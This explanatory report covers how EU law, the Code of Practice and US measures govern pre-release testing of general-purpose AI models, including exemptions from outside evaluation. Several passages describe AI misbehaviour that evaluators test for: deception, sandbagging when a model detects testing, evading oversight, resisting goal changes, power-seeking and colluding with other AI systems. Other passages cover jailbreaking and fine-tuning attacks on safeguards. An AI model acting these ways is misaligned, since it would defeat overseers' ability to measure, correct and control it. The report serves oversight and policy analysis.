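# Pre-deployment evaluation and outside evaluator access for general-purpose AI models

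## What the rules govern and whom they bind

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it. This report covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program, translate and analyse, and which other companies build into their own products. At first, developers decided what to test and whether to let outsiders check the results. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the AI Act) then required providers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they find. A Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sets out in detail how providers can do this, and American states and the White House have since added their own measures.

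### Models, systems and the companies along the chain

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a working product that combines the model with an interface and any other software it needs. European legislators wanted to distinguish the two for legal certainty, according to *Recital 97* of the Act's preamble, published by the Future of Life Institute. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares the model to a jet engine and the system to an aircraft. The engine maker cannot know every aircraft that will carry the engine, so some of the risk has to be dealt with in the engine itself.

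The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The European Commission considers that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and also counts as a system, because it usually has an interface. The rules for models and the rules for systems can therefore both apply to the same agent.

Suppose a company trains a language model, a software firm builds a loan-assessment tool on it, and a bank buys the tool. The first company is the model's provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The software firm is a downstream provider because it integrates a model into a system. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its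 own authority in its professional work.

Each of these roles has its own duties. The model's provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the software firm enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is classed as having systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure it against cyberattack. The software firm is responsible for the tool and, because credit scoring is a high-risk use, must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, although the law firm Steptoe points out that amendments of July 2026 gave companies more time to do so. If the tool interacts directly with loan applicants, the software firm must also design it so that they know they are dealing with a machine. The bank has the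 duties that come with using the tool, including human supervision.

A company that builds a product on its own model holds both roles. It therefore has both the model duties and the system duties, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines in the trade publication PPC Land. If another company builds the product, the original developer keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union.

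The software firm might train the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on old loan files. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, the firm becomes a model provider itself only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power that went into the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 10²⁵ of its own. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below this threshold. A firm that crosses it has to document only its changes and the new training data.

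### Evaluation and audit

A model evaluation is a test of the model itself. It may measure what the model can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw; what it tends to do, such as deceive a user when that would help it finish a task; or what it still does with its safeguards in place, such as comply with a forbidden request when a user keeps rewording it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), gives benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies as examples of methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

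An audit examines whether the company did what its own policy or the law required. The auditor may find the answer in records and interviews, without prompting the model. An audit can therefore reach a different result from an evaluation of the model. A developer that ran every test it had promised would pass an audit of that promise even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything, and a developer with chaotic records might have a harmless model. Article 55 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, requires evaluation but does not mention audits.

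### Placing on the market

Most pre-release duties depend on what the Act calls "placing on the market", the first time a provider makes a model available in the Union in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission interprets this to include offering the model for download, via a cloud service or an API (an interface through which other programs call the model), and integrating it into an app. The Commission also counts a company's internal use if the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, but a provider from outside the Union must also appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market.

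The AI Act covers less before a model is placed on the market. Article 2(8), as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

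Some duties nonetheless begin earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk condition or the provider learns that it will, which can happen during training. The provider must also assess risks that stem from the model's development. Under the Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory completes at least one full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

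This leaves it unclear when the Act covers internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work. A model that helps a company's engineers might fall under the research exclusion, but if it runs a process essential to the company's products, the Commission would treat it as already on the market. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

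### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

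Regulators cannot measure such a property directly, so the Act uses the total computation used in training as a proxy. This is counted in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities of the highest class. That threshold is a hundred times the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. In 2025 CSET placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk class.

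A provider can contest the presumption in the same notification that reports the model has met the threshold. It may argue that the model lacks capabilities of the highest class or for some other reason presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties stop applying once the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also impose the extra duties on a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An open-source licence does not exempt a model from these duties.

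In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold would soon cover more than the most advanced models, because by some estimates hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore criteria other than computing power, and state openly that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier of capability.

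The threshold has not changed since. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pressing to raise it in the summer of 2025, partly to spare their own companies. Reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The July 2026 amendments did not change the figure, which is still 10²⁵ in the early September version of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. The Commission could change it by a delegated act, which is secondary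 legislation and does not require reopening the Act.

These forecasts count models, whereas the chairs counted providers, and one provider may have many models, so the forecasts do not disprove the assumption of 5 to 15 providers. But they make it likely that the threshold will cover companies some way behind the leaders, for which the safety chapter was not written. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office should concentrate on the few leading providers. The office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has only about 35 people working on enforcement.

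### Law, code and pledge

The AI Act is binding law, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines. Soares puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission began enforcement in late August 2026 by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and in October it was reviewing their answers on safety and security, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply a breach.

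The Code is voluntary. It offers one way to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. This makes compliance easier to show but does not guarantee it. CSET overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity", which the two articles reserve for harmonised standards.

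Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and many signatories are small, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how many companies the chapter binds in practice.

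A company that does not sign is still bound by the same law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) on signing the Code, it must show compliance by other adequate means, report its measures to the AI Office, and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Meta is in this position for all its duties, and xAI for those on transparency and copyright.

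A pledge has no legal force, and a company that breaks one risks mainly its reputation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a pledge, and NDTV Profit (2026) named the six companies that signed it in *'Robust Internal Control'*. Among American laws, California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as WXXI News (2026) reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Both laws concern "frontier" models, the usual term for the most capable models at a given time.

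| Instrument | Legal force | Date of effect | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the Union market, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Published 10 July 2025 | Signatories; the safety chapter concerns models with systemic risk |
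| California SB 53 | Binding state law | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding state law | 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | See *Disclosure and audit duties in the United States* | See *Disclosure and audit duties in the United States* |
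| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order to federal agencies | 2026 | Federal agencies; for developers, see *Testing by governments* |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Signed 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |

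## What European rules require to be tested before release

One clause of Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). As part of this evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red teaming, to find and reduce systemic risks. Separate clauses cover risk assessment, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

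The article does not list the risks to test for, describe a test, set a score above which a provider must hold a model back, or specify how long before release testing must happen. The Code supplies most of these details for its signatories. It is still the obvious standard of comparison for a company that has not signed, such as Meta.

### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for finding, measuring and reducing systemic risks. The Framework contains the criteria the company will apply to each model and estimates of when the company expects to build a model more dangerous than any it already has. According to the text of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute, the company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before that model reaches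 the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training computation. These tests need not meet the Code's full quality standard. Before release, the company must complete a full assessment, but it can reuse any earlier parts that are still valid.

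The full assessment begins with a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power and the welfare of animals. The company keeps the risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks, whatever else it finds:

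- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. A model might make such weapons much easier to develop or obtain, or make an attack more destructive.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks. A model might contribute by automating the search for software flaws, for example.
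- Harmful manipulation, in which someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also consider the possible sources of each risk, which the Code sorts mainly into capabilities (what the model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its circumstances allow it to do). Several entries concern agents. The capabilities include long-horizon planning, evading human oversight, and a model's reasoning about itself, including the ability to know that someone is testing it. The propensities include harmful resistance to changes in its goals, seeking power, and colluding with other AI systems. The affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight. The European Commission refers to the entries on autonomy, planning, tools and oversight in its answer on how the AI Act covers agents,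 but describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

A company must consider the sources on this list when it identifies risks and then run evaluations relevant to each one, but a source's place on the list does not require any particular test. Long-horizon planning therefore matters mainly through its connection to loss of control, a risk every signatory must assess. The Code's description of that risk mentions deception, self-replication, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, but not planning. Companies have considerable freedom to decide how much of their testing should measure whether a model can pursue a plan over weeks or months.

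Next, the company writes scenarios that describe how each risk might lead to harm. For cyber offence, one scenario might involve a small criminal group that uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write code to exploit it. Another might involve government hackers who use the model to speed up work they can already do. Under the Code, the company decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. This choice affects the later tests, because testers must give the model at least as much technical help as the attackers in the scenarios could.

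The company then gathers evidence that is independent of the model, such as records of past incidents, scientific literature, forecasts and interviews with experts, and evaluates the model itself. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks is unlikely to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The company uses this evidence to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the company can express the estimate as a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate".

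The company uses these estimates and its own criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If so, it may proceed; otherwise, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment.

### What makes an evaluation good enough

The evaluations in a full assessment must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a test where a model tries to break into 100 simulated computer networks, internal validity means that the result is accurate for those networks. The result may be inaccurate if the solutions were in the model's training data, if a software bug stops the model from finishing, or if the testers run each task once and report a lucky score. The Code suggests larger samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and close inspection of the steps the model took.

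A result is externally valid if it holds outside the test. A simulated network, for example, may lack the staff who would notice an intruder on a real one. Testers can address this by using varied environments and documenting how each differs from real conditions. A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it with the same data, methods and conditions. A provider might show this through independent replication, or by securely giving the AI Office the test data and code.

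A low score can come from a weak model or from weak testing. Testers therefore need to draw out the model's full ability, through what evaluators call elicitation. They can give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training for the task. They can also improve its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it run commands and check its own work. The Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, and adds two minimum conditions:

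- The testers must match the ability of the misusers in the risk scenarios to get results from the model.
- The test setup must match the way the provider expects people to use the model, including the tools it will have in planned products. If the provider knows how companies use similar models, it must take those uses into account too, unless it can rule them out for the new model.

A provider that plans to sell a coding agent cannot meet these conditions by testing the model only in a chat window. It might try to make the first condition easier to meet by assuming that all attackers are unskilled, but the general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation would still apply.

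Elicitation must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers. The Code's definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming when the model detects an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, provided that the reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers. They can also use techniques that measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight. The duty to minimise the risk leaves open whether any current technique can rule it out.

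Many release decisions depend on safeguards, since a model capable of serious harm may still refuse harmful requests. The more a decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test it, including under attack. Attacks include jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's refusals, and fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model further to remove them. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective over time. This is especially difficult when anyone can download the model, because attackers can work on their own copies and the provider cannot recall them.

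### Tiers, the safety margin and the duty not to proceed

For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do. It may also consider what the model tends to do, or estimates of the likely harm. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the signatory has decided in advance what would count as the next level of risk. For other systemic risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

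Reaching a tier does not automatically prevent release, because the Framework also describes the safeguards a model needs at each tier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a template to help companies write such frameworks (METR, 2025). The template's tier of highest concern is "unacceptable", meaning that the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. A company using the template could therefore release a model at this tier if its safeguards were adequate.

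The company must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria for acceptable risk. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, errors in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and safeguards that might fail. If the company still finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead. Otherwise it may not release the model, use it, or develop it further. It must take the necessary steps, which can include stronger safeguards, restricted access, or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again.

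The margin can affect how a provider may release a model. Suppose a provider tests its models on 100 simulated break-ins and sets a cyber tier at a success rate of 50%. Under its Framework, a model at this tier may go only to vetted customers, with a filter that blocks requests for attack code. A new model succeeds in 46 break-ins. Without a margin, it is below the tier, and the provider can offer it to everyone with its usual safeguards.

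But 46% is only an estimate of the model's ability. If the tasks are a random sample of the break-ins that matter, the standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 46% by chance. Suppose also that users of the provider's previous model built better tools for it and raised its success rate 6 points above what the provider's own testers had achieved. To allow for both chance and better tools, the provider sets a margin of 8 points and treats any score of 42% or more as having reached the tier.

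The new model needs the filter and the restrictions on customers. The provider must test the filter under attack and assess the risk again before release. If attackers can still get past the filter too easily, the provider may have to withhold the model. With a margin of 3 points, the tier would have taken effect at 47%, and the same model would have gone on general release. Testing on 400 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points, but it would not correct for poor elicitation.

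The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no formula for it. The provider must describe the margin in its report to the AI Office, but the Code does not expressly require the provider to set the margin before seeing the model's score. A provider under commercial pressure could therefore choose a margin that leaves its model just below the tier, and an outsider who saw only the final decision would find this hard to detect.

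Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026 because of cyber risk. Users without formal security training had reportedly used Mythos to find software flaws and build working attacks. According to Mondaq, Anthropic limited access to selected and vetted partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. This matches the Code's suggestion that a provider can release a model in stages, beginning with vetted users. Although Anthropic has signed the Code, the company itself judged how much access was safe, without a European authority making that decision.

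### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code gives providers a detailed procedure and lets them set the level of risk at which it takes effect. Two companies could run the same test, get the same score and reach opposite decisions, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a common risk tier or a maximum probability of harm. A practical reason for leaving these out is that tests and models change quickly, and a score written into the rules in 2025 might have meant little a year later. The drawback is that a company can satisfy its own criteria by making them lenient or vague.

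Many of the safety frameworks that companies had published by 2025 appear to have been vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

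These scores are a harsh measure because AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices. They also cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and they come from SaferAI, a campaigning organisation. Even so, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore does not come from a lack of known methods. A threshold with no measurable condition would also appear to breach the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks.

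Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. Providers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and she writes that nobody compels them to disclose that these are choices they made. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

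Her claim about disclosure is too strong for signatories. The Code requires them to justify their criteria, explain how they decided to proceed, and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can ask to see. A bigger problem is that the Office may receive a full explanation from each company and still have no common scale for comparing them. The public sees much less than the Office does.

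The Office has begun to narrow the companies' discretion in at least one respect. Some frameworks measure a new model's risk against that of models competitors have already released. Under this "marginal risk" approach, a company might relax its safeguards because a rival's model is already just as dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warned that standards could fall across the industry if every company did this. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office accepted such clauses in a report of 3 August 2026 only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The report followed a meeting of the taskforce in which signatories and the Office discuss how to apply the Code.

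Companies have also been explaining their practices in the Code's terms. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had done so just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. This may make frameworks easier to compare, but a company can adopt the Code's terms without changing its own thresholds.

### The Model Report

A signatory reports the result of its assessment to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The central part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also state the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and whether any outsiders influenced the decision.

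The rest of the report contains material the Office can use to check the argument. The provider describes the model, how it has used the model and how it expects others to use it. It supplies all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks and explains how it ran and scored the tests, how it drew out the model's abilities and, where possible, how the model compares with people. It also has to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. It lists the safeguards and their limitations, outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and includes any available reports by outside evaluators.

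The report must also specify how the provider intends the model to behave: which principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. A provider might leave out an intended behaviour that would raise awkward questions. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests checking for such omissions by comparing the specification with the provider's advertising, its Framework and the evaluations it chose to run. If a provider advertises a model as an autonomous worker, for example, one would expect the specification to cover autonomous work.

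For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. In a test of an agent, a sample might be the full record of its actions on one task. The samples can reveal problems that don't show up in a summary score, such as a broken tool or a model that refused to attempt the task.

Five samples are too few to detect rare behaviour, however. If a model deliberately underperforms in 5% of its runs, the chance that five random samples include an example is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. Even at the 5% rate, the Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an example, and someone would still have to recognise it. The Code partly addresses this by letting the Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples. The provider must also include any record that significantly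 affects the understanding of a risk, but it can only include records it has found.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the provider places the model on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and any information about major changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results or the samples. The Office might therefore have the provider's argument without most of the supporting evidence for about three weeks after release.

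Providers must update the report when something seriously undermines the justification, such as an incident, a new set of tools or a better test. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Providers must generally send an update on their most capable models at least every six months. Small companies may give less detail. The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

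### Why release does not need approval

A provider can send its Model Report to the AI Office and release the model on the same day. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to read the report first, whereas a new medicine needs a regulator's authorisation before it can go on sale in the Union. Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether to release the model and bears the legal consequences if the Commission later finds a breach.

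The Commission supervises mainly after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent two groups of requests for information in late August 2026. The first concerned training data and copyright. The second covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and went to recipients that included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, but by then people may have been using it for months.

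## When an outside evaluator must be brought in

No authority has to approve a model's release, so outside evaluators may be the only people beyond the company who test it before the public uses it. The AI Act does not require a provider to hire them. The European Commission's *Recital 114* mentions adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties, but the binding parts of the Act also allow either kind of testing. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who must run it. Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, includes, where applicable, a description of "internal and/or external adversarial testing", as the law firm CMS quotes it in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*.

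The words "as appropriate" can be read in two ways. They may let providers choose whichever kind of testing they prefer, or they may mean that the risk determines which kind is appropriate, so that internal testing alone would not be enough for some models. Only the Court of Justice could settle which reading is correct.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code sets the firmer duty. Unless it qualifies for one of two exemptions, a signatory must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a provider that uses a team of cyberattack specialists to satisfy it for cyber offence might still need another evaluator to test for biological weapons.

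A provider that has not signed the Code has no duty to bring in an outside evaluator, so Meta, which has not signed, could argue that its internal tests are enough. But the AI Office would compare those tests with what the Code requires. CSET called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Meta's argument may also get harder to make over time, because Article 55 requires protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If most leading companies use outside evaluators, the Commission could claim that internal testing no longer meets that standard. Providers could dispute this, because the clause concerns how they test and does not mention who does the testing.

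Appendix 3.5 is less binding on signatories than its wording suggests. A company that signs the code and skips outside evaluation breaks a voluntary commitment. To fine it, the Commission would presumably have to show that the company's testing also fell short of Article 55.

### The exemption for similar models

A signatory does not need an outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it already considers safe. It makes this comparison risk by risk, and for a single version of each model. The older model, which the Code calls a safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

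- It reached the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, the provider has completed a full assessment of it under the Code and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).
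- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass three tests against the reference model:

- After working through the possible risks, the provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The provider may ignore a negligible margin of error, and also minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
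- The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The provider must also leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

Suppose a company's main model scores 80 on a benchmark of general ability and 40 on a benchmark of cyberattack skills. The company then builds a smaller model that scores 72 and 35. If the scenarios and safeguards are the same for both models, the company can release the smaller one without an outside evaluator. The company also builds a version for programmers, which scores 79 and 48. Because this version scores higher than the main model on cyberattack skills, an outside evaluator must test it for that risk. It might still pass the comparison for biological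 weapons, in which case the company could rely on its own staff to test for that risk.

As a result, the exemption will rarely cover a company's new flagship, which will normally score higher than its predecessor, but will often cover smaller models and routine updates. This difference makes sense because evaluators are scarce and would probably learn little from testing a weaker copy of a familiar model.

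However, the exemption does not require the reference model to have had an outside evaluation. If the model was on the market before 10 July 2025, it need not have gone through the Code's assessment either. In their statement on the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the market. Each could serve as a reference model for its own developer, unless there has since been reason to think its risks unacceptable.

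A provider could also build a chain of comparisons, because an exempt model can become the reference for the next one once the AI Office has its Model Report. If each new version gains one point on the cyber benchmark and the provider treats each gain as minor, the eleventh version will be ten points above the first, and no outsider will have tested the versions in between. Appendix 2 does not expressly rule this out, but the AI Office could object that ten points are no longer minor and that, under the Code, signatories are asked to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

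The third test depends largely on *known* differences, and a provider that runs fewer evaluations will know of fewer differences. Lightweight benchmarks measure ability, so they may not reveal that a new version has become more willing to deceive its users or ignore their instructions, which matters a great deal for an agent.

The exemption also favours established companies. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference, and it will rarely know enough about a competitor's closed model to use that instead. It might therefore need outside evaluators even for a model weaker than one a larger rival can release without them.

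The provider itself compares an exempt model with the reference model, and nobody else has to confirm the comparison before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore overstates the protection when it describes an exempt model as "already proven comparably safe". The provider must still justify the comparison in its Model Report, and a reference model can lose its status, for example if an incident reveals an unacceptable risk. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete every part of the assessment it skipped. The Code does not expressly require it to withdraw the exempt model in the meantime, unless the new information means that the exempt model's own risks are no longer acceptable.

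### The exemption for a failed search

A signatory may also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it has tried and failed to appoint a qualified one. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. Qualified evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and information security in place, and must agree to protect any trade secrets they need to access.

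After a failed search, the provider must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The provider in the earlier example sets a cyber tier at a 50% success rate and treats any score of 42% or more as having reached it. Without an outside check, it might widen its margin from 8 points to 10, and a model that scored 41% would then need the tier's restrictions. The Code does not specify how much weight to give the uncertainty, so another provider could widen its margin by half a point, or conclude that its original margin was wide enough.

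How often providers can use this exemption depends on the supply of evaluators and the terms providers offer them. The condition is that the provider *fails to appoint* an evaluator, which is easier to meet than a condition that no qualified evaluator exists. A company might offer an unattractive contract, receive no acceptable applications, and report that its search had failed. The AI Office could question whether such a search was genuine and would be right to ask what the company had offered. The exemption is more likely to be justified for risks that few people know how to test, or for a small company without established contacts. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the Office for support.

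There is little public evidence on how often signatories use either exemption, because they explain their reasons to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. Answers to the questions the Commission asked about independent evaluations in August 2026 may eventually provide more evidence.

### How the duty took shape

The first draft of the Code, dated 14 November 2024, proposed a broad but loosely worded duty. Signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The AI Office was one of the suggested testers. The whole commitment applied "as appropriate", especially to models in the higher tiers of severity. It could also include an outside review of the company's safety framework and evidence, which is closer to an audit. The drafters invited comments on when outside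 assessment would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, who would be a suitable evaluator, and how to allow for the industry's immaturity.

A second draft followed in December, and a third on 11 March 2025. The third draft narrowed the duty and included a grace period until November 2025, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). It also separated outside assessment before release from assessment afterwards. The Commission took comments until 30 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

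Technology companies wanted to make outside assessment optional. Microsoft argued for this in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which its German subsidiary sent to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025)). Microsoft pointed out that Recital 114 allows internal or outside testing. It said that few outsiders could assess systemic risks at the model level, and that nobody had yet established reliable criteria for judging whether their tests were valid. It therefore argued that mandatory assessment would use up limited resources without a clear benefit. Microsoft suggested more flexible ways to involve outsiders, such as bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws, and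 contributions to a company's own tests.

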